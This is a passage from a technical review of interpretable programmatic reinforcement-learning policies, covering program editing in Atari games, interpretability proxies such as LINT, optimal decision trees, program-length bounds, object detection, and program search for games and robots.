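Kohler and colleagues edited INTERPRETER's programs themselves. In the game Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, and the manual describes the goal as rescuing divers. But the reward comes from shooting enemies, so the trained policies rarely took the divers they had collected to the surface. The researchers took a 32-node program and added one rule at the top that makes the submarine go up whenever it has a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

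Making this edit required understanding the game and one variable, but hardly any of the program, because the new rule overrides everything below it. Bastani and colleagues had repaired their Pong tree in the same way. Such rules are easy to add to any policy that runs as code, including a neural network, by putting an `if` statement in front of it.

The Pong edit depended more on reading the program. One of the six `if` statements in the program above tests the enemy's height instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake does no harm there, but it does when the enemy stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The edited program did equally well in the normal game and no longer got worse against the motionless enemy. Earlier work had found that Pong agents tend to follow the enemy, so the researchers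 knew what to look for, which made this an easier test than finding an unknown fault.

Nineteen machine learning practitioners also rated four kinds of Pong policy from 0 to 10. The alternatives to INTERPRETER's program included a set of polynomials with dozens of coefficients and a long list of logical rules. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings for how well people could see which inputs mattered and follow the decision, and for how much they trusted it. But participants were told that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and they were never asked to work out which action a policy would take, so the ratings measure how readable the policies look.

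### Names that explain and names that don't

A reader has to know what a program's variables and actions refer to. Even in the short Pong program, someone who doesn't know that `RIGHT` means up will misread every branch that uses it.

Clear feature names don't help when a program combines the features in odd ways. Kohler and colleagues defend INTERPRETER's use of differences between features by saying that a difference can represent a distance along one axis. `Player.y - Ball.y` is such a distance. But the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height and compares the result with 1.24, a test with no obvious meaning.

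In another example, an expert's plan for fertilising maize applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser after 39, 45 and 80 days. INTERPRETER's program copies the plan perfectly but is much harder to understand, because it uses tests such as whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −39.5. When nitrogen is zero, this is a roundabout way of checking whether 40 days have passed.

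The problem is worst when the inputs have no names. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extracts a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man using 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In the paper's worked example, the tree picks action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, feature 7 (0.00) is below 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08. A reader can follow each comparison, but nothing in the decision refers to a ghost, a pellet or a wall.

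They tested this tree on 50 people, far more than the LEAPS team had. Each participant saw the tree and four game states and had to infer the tree's action. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and a rating of trust from 1 to 5. High accuracy would show that people can trace decisions, but not that they know why, for example, the agent turns left at a junction. The study used only one tree, so it can't show whether trees are easier to follow than other kinds of policy.

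Qian and colleagues use a language model to describe their trees in words, and leave it to future work to give the features a meaning. Kohler and colleagues had warned about a similar use, because a fluent explanation may come from what the language model has already learned about the game instead of from the policy.

### Size and running time as substitutes for readers

Testing people is expensive, so most papers count nodes or leaves instead. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues argued that a single count can't be right, because a person reads only part of a tree to follow one decision. They proposed using the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it.

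Both measures depend heavily on how the policy is written. In the 2024 experiments, the same trees with 64 tests ran at least three times as fast in plain Python as in a standard machine learning library. The 2025 method therefore first rewrites every policy as plain Python that does one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same score whatever their size.

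Trees are easier to read than small neural networks when measured by running time, but a network can be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. Kohler and colleagues consider both results plausible. Earlier studies of classifiers found that people understand trees better than equations, but a compact network may be easier to read in full than a very deep tree. They did not test either measure on people.

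Their method also has trouble with loops. A `while` loop written out as a plain sequence of operations gets longer or shorter depending on the state, so the size of the policy changes during a run. Karel programs rely on loops to stay short, so they have no fixed score.

Length can be a poor guide to how readable a policy is, even without loops. The original FourCorner program is long, but one sentence describes everything it does. Each condition in a six-unit ReLU network can combine readings from all of a robot's sensors, even though the network is short. Ringer and Tokic pruned their trees to fewer leaves, but they accept that leaf count may be the wrong measure, because people may find a larger tree with clear attributes easier to read than a smaller one. They call for controlled user studies to settle this.

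### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues replaced the human reader with a language model, GPT-4. Their score, LINT, works as follows:

1. One copy of the model receives a program and a description of its language, and explains the program in everyday words, without going line by line.
2. A second copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy writes a new one.
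3. A third copy receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and tries to rebuild the program. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.
4. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original.

They tested the score on programs they had deliberately made harder to read. They took 20 computer-written policies for the strategy game MicroRTS and added 10 or 23 lines to each that don't affect its behaviour. The last column compares each original with another program picked at random from the same set.

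| Comparison with the original | No added lines | 10 added lines | 23 added lines | Random other program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action chosen | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| Same results against ten opponents | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% |
| Difference in units and resources (lower is closer) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 | 0.418 |

With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt program was no closer to the original than a random one. The score also separated ordinary C programs from prize-winning entries in a contest for unreadable code. The model rebuilt all ten ordinary programs perfectly but could not rebuild any of the contest entries.

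In the MicroRTS test, counting lines would have put the three versions in the same order as the score did. A more useful test would compare programs of the same length that differ in clarity. The score also seems to depend on the model's knowledge of the language. Adding 71 useless lines to human-written Java policies lowered the share of matching actions only from 98% to 85%, although these programs may have been longer to begin with. Bashir and colleagues warn that the model may have more knowledge of a game than the program's readers, or less knowledge of the programming language.

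A rebuilt program can also behave correctly even if the explanation missed something. In one example, the original program gives top priority to training workers by placing that order in an inner loop. The rebuilt version loses the inner loop but plays the same way, because the player doesn't have enough resources for anything else early in the game. If the player started with a barracks and more resources, the two programs might play differently.

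Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard. They also advise against using LINT as a search objective, because the search could favour programs whose explanations repeat the code in disguised form.

### Strategies meant for human players

The lack of human tests matters most when the program is supposed to teach people something. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues want to learn chess strategies that players can adopt to improve their game, and they write these strategies as logical rules. The rule for a fork, for example, describes a move after which the moved piece attacks two squares that hold opposing pieces. Chess players already think in such terms, which is a better reason than a low node count to expect the rules to be readable.

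The rules were learned from 1,297 moves by beginners and tested on 100 more. As measured by a strong chess engine, they came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did. Beating random play is a low bar, and a player who followed these rules would be copying beginners.

Krishnan and colleagues also trained a network to write Karel programs. It matched or beat LEAPS on five of the six original tasks after trying at most 63 different programs per task, though it had first trained on 50,000 others. They cite earlier findings that interpretability is related to a model's size and the number of concepts a reader must keep in mind. But they measured only how well the strategies work, and left testing whether people understand them or play better with them to future work.

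Controlled tests of people reading programmatic policies are rare at the end of 2026. The three described here had 3, 19 and 50 participants, and none tested whether readers can predict what a policy will do in unfamiliar situations. Research on other kinds of explanation shows that such tests are practical. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered factual questions about what a team of robots could do, and got more right with a new kind of summary than with an older one. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people used a written explanation to predict an agent's next move. The same design would work for programs. One group could read the code while another watched recordings of the policy, and both could then predict its actions in new states.

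## What performance costs, and what limits scale

A policy short enough to read may earn less reward than a neural network. The language may be unable to express a better policy, the search may fail to find one that exists, or the inputs may leave out something the task requires. Most comparisons don't separate these causes. The 2018 racing program took 45% longer than its teacher to lap Aalborg, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the same language can express a faster program. The cause matters because a richer language helps only if the current one can't express a better policy.

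### The best possible small tree

We can tell whether the language or the search is limiting a policy's performance only if we know the best policy the language can express. Vos and Verwer compute this policy for decision trees of a fixed depth in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their method, OMDT, needs a complete model of the task, including the probability and reward of every transition.

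It starts from a standard way to solve a decision process as a linear program. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted by γ. The program is

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}R_{s,a} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a} - \gamma\sum_{s',a}P_{s',s,a}\,x_{s',a} = p_0(s) \ \text{ for every } s$$

where $R_{s,a}$ is the average reward for the action, $P_{s',s,a}$ is the probability that it leads from $s'$ to $s$, and $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The constraint makes departures from each state match arrivals. For example, if an agent starts in the only state and stays there forever with γ = 0.9, then $x$ = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, as required.

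Vos and Verwer then add binary variables. For a tree of depth 3, these select a feature and a threshold for each of the seven tests and an action for each of the eight leaves. Further constraints assign each state to the leaf it reaches and force $x_{s,a}$ to zero for every action except that leaf's. A general-purpose solver improves the tree while lowering an upper bound on the reward any tree of that depth could achieve. When the tree's reward equals the bound, this proves that the tree is optimal.

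The table shows some of their 13 tasks. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches the best policy of any size.

| Task | States | VIPER, depth 3 | OMDT, depth 3, two hours | Time to prove the tree optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 s |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 98 s |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | over 2 hours |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 s |
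| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 408 s |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,533 s |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | over 2 hours |

VIPER's teacher was the exact optimal policy, with exact Q-values, so VIPER's losses can't be due to a poor teacher. On the smallest lake, the size limit lowered performance by 0.04, and VIPER's search lowered it by another 0.29. On all seven tasks where the solver finished its proof, the size limit lowered performance by at most 0.05, while VIPER fell as much as 0.66 below the best tree.

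VIPER failed for different reasons on the lake and on XOR. On the 12 × 12 lake, the agent slips sideways on the ice and must avoid holes. The teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the map, so VIPER used some of the tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But an agent following the small tree never reaches that side, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. This is an example of the representation gap. In XOR, the right action depends on two features jointly, and splitting on either one alone leaves the labels about as mixed as before. CART chooses one split at a time, so it has no basis for choosing the correct first split, even though a small tree can represent the whole policy.

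Copying the optimal policy exactly can also make a tree larger than necessary. On a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree that reproduced the optimal policy in every state needed 68 tests, while OMDT's tree achieved the same return with seven.

OMDT's computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The largest lake has only 144 states, yet two hours weren't enough to prove that OMDT's tree was the best possible within the size limit, so its remaining shortfall of 0.32 could come from that limit or from the unfinished search. Tic-tac-toe needs 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints. After five minutes OMDT's tree was slightly worse than random play, and after two hours it was still well behind VIPER's. OMDT also needs a table of every transition, while VIPER needs only a simulator. The tasks are small, and most have few actions. VIPER needed thousands of leaves for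 the half-cheetah robot, so small trees aren't nearly optimal for every task.

### How long must a good program be?

A policy written in a language with loops might need far less text than one written as a tree. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon prove limits on program length for one kind of gridworld. Its map is a square divided into polygonal regions, each of which permits movement only in certain directions. The agent must get from a starting point to a target region in as few straight moves as possible.

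One action per region isn't always enough. In one of their examples, the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, going right the first time and left the second. Their language therefore describes a route as a series of subgoals. Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse of 1950 inspired the idea, because its circuits stored only the points in a maze at which to turn. On a map where the path spirals inwards, the program is roughly:

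```
do:
  from the lower-left diagonal:  go to the target if possible,
                                 otherwise to the lower-right diagonal
  from the lower-right diagonal: go to the upper-right diagonal
  from the upper-right diagonal: go to the upper-left diagonal
  from the upper-left diagonal:  go to the lower-left diagonal
until at the target
```

(Each instruction also names the end of the diagonal to keep close to.) Four instructions suffice however many times the path goes round.

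Shabadi and colleagues prove that an optimal program of this kind exists whenever the target is reachable, and that its length grows at most with the fourth power of the number of regions. The argument counts edges. A map with $n$ regions has at most $n^2$ edges between them, and the program starts a new loop each time the path meets a new edge. The $m$-th loop needs at most $12m$ instructions, so the total is at most

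$$\sum_{m=1}^{n^2} 12m \approx 6n^4$$

For ten regions, the formula gives 60,600 instructions. Because the program uses loops, this count doesn't depend on the number of moves in the path. But the coordinates in the instructions can need more digits with every move. If the path has $p$ segments and all corners of the map lie on a grid with $D$ divisions, storing one segment can take space proportional to $pD\log D$.

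The actual programs were much shorter than the bound allows, and their size grew almost in line with the map's. A map with 11 regions took up 8,786 bytes and its program 15,744. With 542 regions, the figures were 538,503 and 576,528. Half a megabyte of subgoals is too long for a person to read, and the program is no more compact than the map it was meant to summarise. Most of these maps were random, so they probably had little regularity for a loop to exploit. Shabadi and colleagues leave open whether shorter programs exist, particularly if a few extra moves are acceptable. The theory also covers only maps that are known, two-dimensional and deterministic. In three dimensions, no algorithm can always decide whether the target is reachable.

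Hu and colleagues prove a more optimistic bound for ProRL, whose programs are chains of conditions. Under a geometric assumption about how the program divides up the states, the return lost by the best program shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. This result depends heavily on the assumption, because each extra condition adds only one more region. The bound also applies only to the best program, which hill climbing may not find.

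### From pixels to named objects

Almost every success in the earlier sections used inputs that a person had already named, such as a car's track position, a Karel robot's view of the next square or the height of a ball. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and a test on any one of them is nearly useless because the ball is usually somewhere else. Genetic programming has produced Atari players that work from raw pixels, as Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*. But most researchers use a separate object detector to supply the program's inputs.

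For Atari, the usual tool is OCAtari, which also supplies the object lists for the controllers of Ahmed and colleagues. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, describe two ways to get the objects:

- **From the screen.** The software looks for the fixed colours of each kind of object and uses rules about where it can appear. In Pong, the enemy's paddle and the score are the same orange, but only the paddle appears between the white lines.
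- **From memory.** The software reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and works out positions from them. To find out what each byte does, the researchers compared it with objects tracked on the screen, and changed bytes to see what moved. This is about 50 times faster.

A program that reads the game's memory has advantages over a player watching the screen. It can follow ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man while they blink out of view, and it doesn't have to find objects in the image, which is the hard part of perception. On seven games, with the screen method as the reference, the memory method scored 94% on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. Two neural networks that learned to find objects scored 77% and 31%. Atari objects have very few pixels, which makes them hard for such networks to detect.

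A policy loses little performance when it uses reliable information about objects instead of pixels. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes object-based agents whose policies were converted into decision trees with VIPER. On nine Atari games, the agents performed about as well as or better than networks that used screen images as input.

The object list can still omit something essential. OCAtari treats walls as background and leaves them out. A Pong player can learn where the walls are because they never change, but Delfosse and colleagues warn that a list without the maze may be inadequate for Ms. Pac-Man. Program search can't make up for this omission, because the programs have no way to sense the corridors.

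### What happens when the detector is wrong

A program uses its inputs without checking them. If the detector labels a tree as the player, a rule about the player's position will use the tree's position. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) reports this error after replacing OCAtari's object lists with a learned detector. The detector worked fairly well on Boxing and Pong, but in Skiing it found only about four of every five objects and often labelled trees as the player.

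The effect of such errors depends on their size and kind. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports acceptable returns in some tests with half-trained detectors, missing objects and objects split in two. Splits did little harm because the policy learned to follow one piece consistently. Random errors in position are worse. In *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026), shifting object coordinates by about 16 to 20 pixels lowered scores in the game Breakout by 30% to 40%. The players in that test were vision-language models rather than programs, but a short program could be just as vulnerable. The Pong controller in the section on language models reacts to a gap of just over 4 pixels, so errors this large would often send its paddle the wrong way.

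Results with robots are also mixed. In *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026), programs for a simulated task with a bowl succeeded in 26 of 30 episodes using camera images, and in 27 when given exact positions. The typical error in the bowl's position was only 0.61 centimetres. With small or ambiguous objects, *ENPIRE* (2026) found that a modern image-segmentation model sometimes outlined the wrong object or none. Sharpening the camera image and letting the coding agent reword its description of the object both helped, but neither solved every case. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that robot programs usually don't check the detector's output, so an early error carries through to every later step.

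### Two kinds of policy with the same inputs

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* argues that unequal inputs can create an apparent advantage for programs, so a fair comparison should give programmatic and neural policies the same inputs. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) did this in a simulated world from 1991, where a population of agents looks for plants to eat and avoids carnivores. Both kinds of agent received the same 28 numbers, mostly distances to the nearest objects in four directions. Each strategy had 4,000 trials with the same random seeds, and a trial ended when the whole population had died or after 2,000 steps.

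The program is a soft decision list with two clauses. How strongly each clause applies is computed from a weighting of all 28 inputs, and the second clause gets only the share left over from the first. If the first applies at 0.7 and the second at 0.5, their weights are 0.7 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The table shows the average number of steps the population survived.

| Policy | Learning and evolution | Learning only | Evolution only |
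|---|---|---|---|
| Soft decision list | 1,277 | 1,149 | 1,013 |
| Neural network | 1,075 | 1,015 | 837 |

With so many trials, the difference of 202 steps is very unlikely to be due to chance. It might have been larger without the time limit, since 23% of the decision-list populations were still alive at the end, compared with 12% of the neural ones.

However, the network is a copy of the 1991 design with a single layer, which can only add up weighted inputs. Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than the networks that evolved without learning. The decision list can make one combination of inputs change the effect of another, which a single layer can't do, so its advantage may come from this flexibility rather than from being a program. A network with one hidden layer would have been a better baseline. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also leave interpreting their policies to future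 work, and a clause that weighs 28 inputs isn't obviously readable.

### One language for fourteen games

Besides choosing the inputs, someone has to design the language, usually for a single kind of task. Gumin and colleagues tried to design one language for 14 games, including chases, mazes, dodgeball and football, which take place in continuous space instead of on a grid.

They set four goals for the language. It should work for every game, cope with incomplete information, be easy to move to other game engines, and keep useful programs short so that a search can find them. Its main sensor sends out a ray and measures how far it travels before it hits something. Most game engines already provide this. For example, the following program walks in whichever direction has the most open space:

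```
(go (maxDirection (raydist #0)))
```

The symbol `#0` stands for each direction that `maxDirection` tries. The best program for the maze game multiplies this distance by two measures of how well the direction fits the way to the goal. The program has no map or memory, yet it usually gets around obstacles, though it can get stuck in wide dead ends.

Besides the grammar, the designers wrote dozens of rules, called antipatterns, that forbid redundant or unhelpful expressions, such as a double negative. These rules can greatly reduce the number of programs to search. For example, in a toy grammar where an expression `E` is either `x` or `f(E, E)`, forbidding `f` as the second argument cuts the number of expressions with up to six levels from 458,330 to six. Some of the real antipatterns also exclude programs whose behavior no allowed program reproduces, so they give up a little expressive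 power for a faster search.

The researchers compared three ways to write the programs, with 20 minutes per game. The first was an exhaustive search, run on a laptop, that tried the shortest programs first. The second was a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5). The third, which they call agentic sketching, combines the two. The agent writes a program with a hole in it, and the search fills the hole.

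| Method | Average score (search = 1) | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

All three used the same language, so these differences come from the search. In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear. Exhaustive search found that the mouse should keep circling the button until cheese fills the map, and only then collect it. The coding agent alone missed this strategy.

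Neural networks trained with PPO scored higher than the programs on average, but mostly because of two games. In one of these, the network learned to press a button very rapidly and scored 157, compared with 24 for agentic sketching. The programs also circled the button, but they scored lower because the language doesn't let them press it as often. Agentic sketching beat PPO in ten of the 14 games and tied in one. In dodgeball, an agent earns nothing until it has picked up a ball, thrown it and hit a moving target. PPO never managed this reliably, but a language with words for the ball and the target makes programs that do it easy to find by chance.

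The scoring favoured the programs because each policy was scored by its worst result over a set of random levels, which the program search also tried to maximise. In one game of cat and mouse, PPO averaged 3,031 but its worst result was 595, so it lost to a program whose worst result was 1,572. Exhaustive search also used far more simulated play than PPO. If most of its two million trials ran for their full minute, it used about 7 billion steps, compared with 100 million for PPO.

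The language has only one numerical constant, 2.5, which a program can double or multiply. This keeps exhaustive search feasible, but the search can't tune a threshold or a braking distance. Gumin and colleagues call this their main limitation and say they found no efficient way to combine the search with gradient training of constants.

### Learning the vocabulary for a robot

Programs for robots need a more specialised vocabulary. To pick up a block, an earlier system called ReGuS used conditions such as `Near`, `Above` and `Holding`, and actions such as `closeGripper`. People supplied all of these, and a robot that can only push needs a different set. Language models also depend on human-designed building blocks like these. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* cites a test in which the success of twelve leading models at robot programming fell sharply without them.

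Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Refinement-Guided Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, try to learn this vocabulary. Their system, RoboScribe, works as follows:

1. A person steers a simulated robot through the task 50 times.
2. RoboScribe trains one neural controller to do the whole task, which usually fails.
3. It compares the failed runs with the demonstrations and learns a condition that separates them, such as "the gripper is close to the block".
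4. This condition becomes a subgoal, with separate controllers for reaching it and for continuing from there. If a controller still fails, RoboScribe splits its part of the task again.
5. If the same subgoals recur for several objects, they become the body of a loop. A further learned condition decides which object comes next.

For stacking blocks, that last condition requires every block with a lower destination to be in place first. The tasks needed 2.2 to 5.6 rounds of splitting on average. In the simplest task, ten demonstrations were enough for a 99.8% success rate.

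RoboScribe mostly shifts the designer's work rather than reducing it. People still provide the demonstrations and a grammar with distances and angles, and a detector must already have identified every object and its position. The learned actions are neural networks with two layers of 256 units, so, as with Qiu and Zhu's programs, a reader can follow the order of the steps but not how the robot carries them out.

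The networks also seem to limit how far the loop generalises. After training on towers of four blocks, RoboScribe built towers of five in 55% of attempts and towers of six in 15%. A neural method trained on progressively taller towers succeeded in less than 5% of attempts when it moved from four blocks to a taller tower. The loop works for any number of blocks, so RoboScribe's drop from 55% to 15% probably comes from the networks, which had never placed a block that high.
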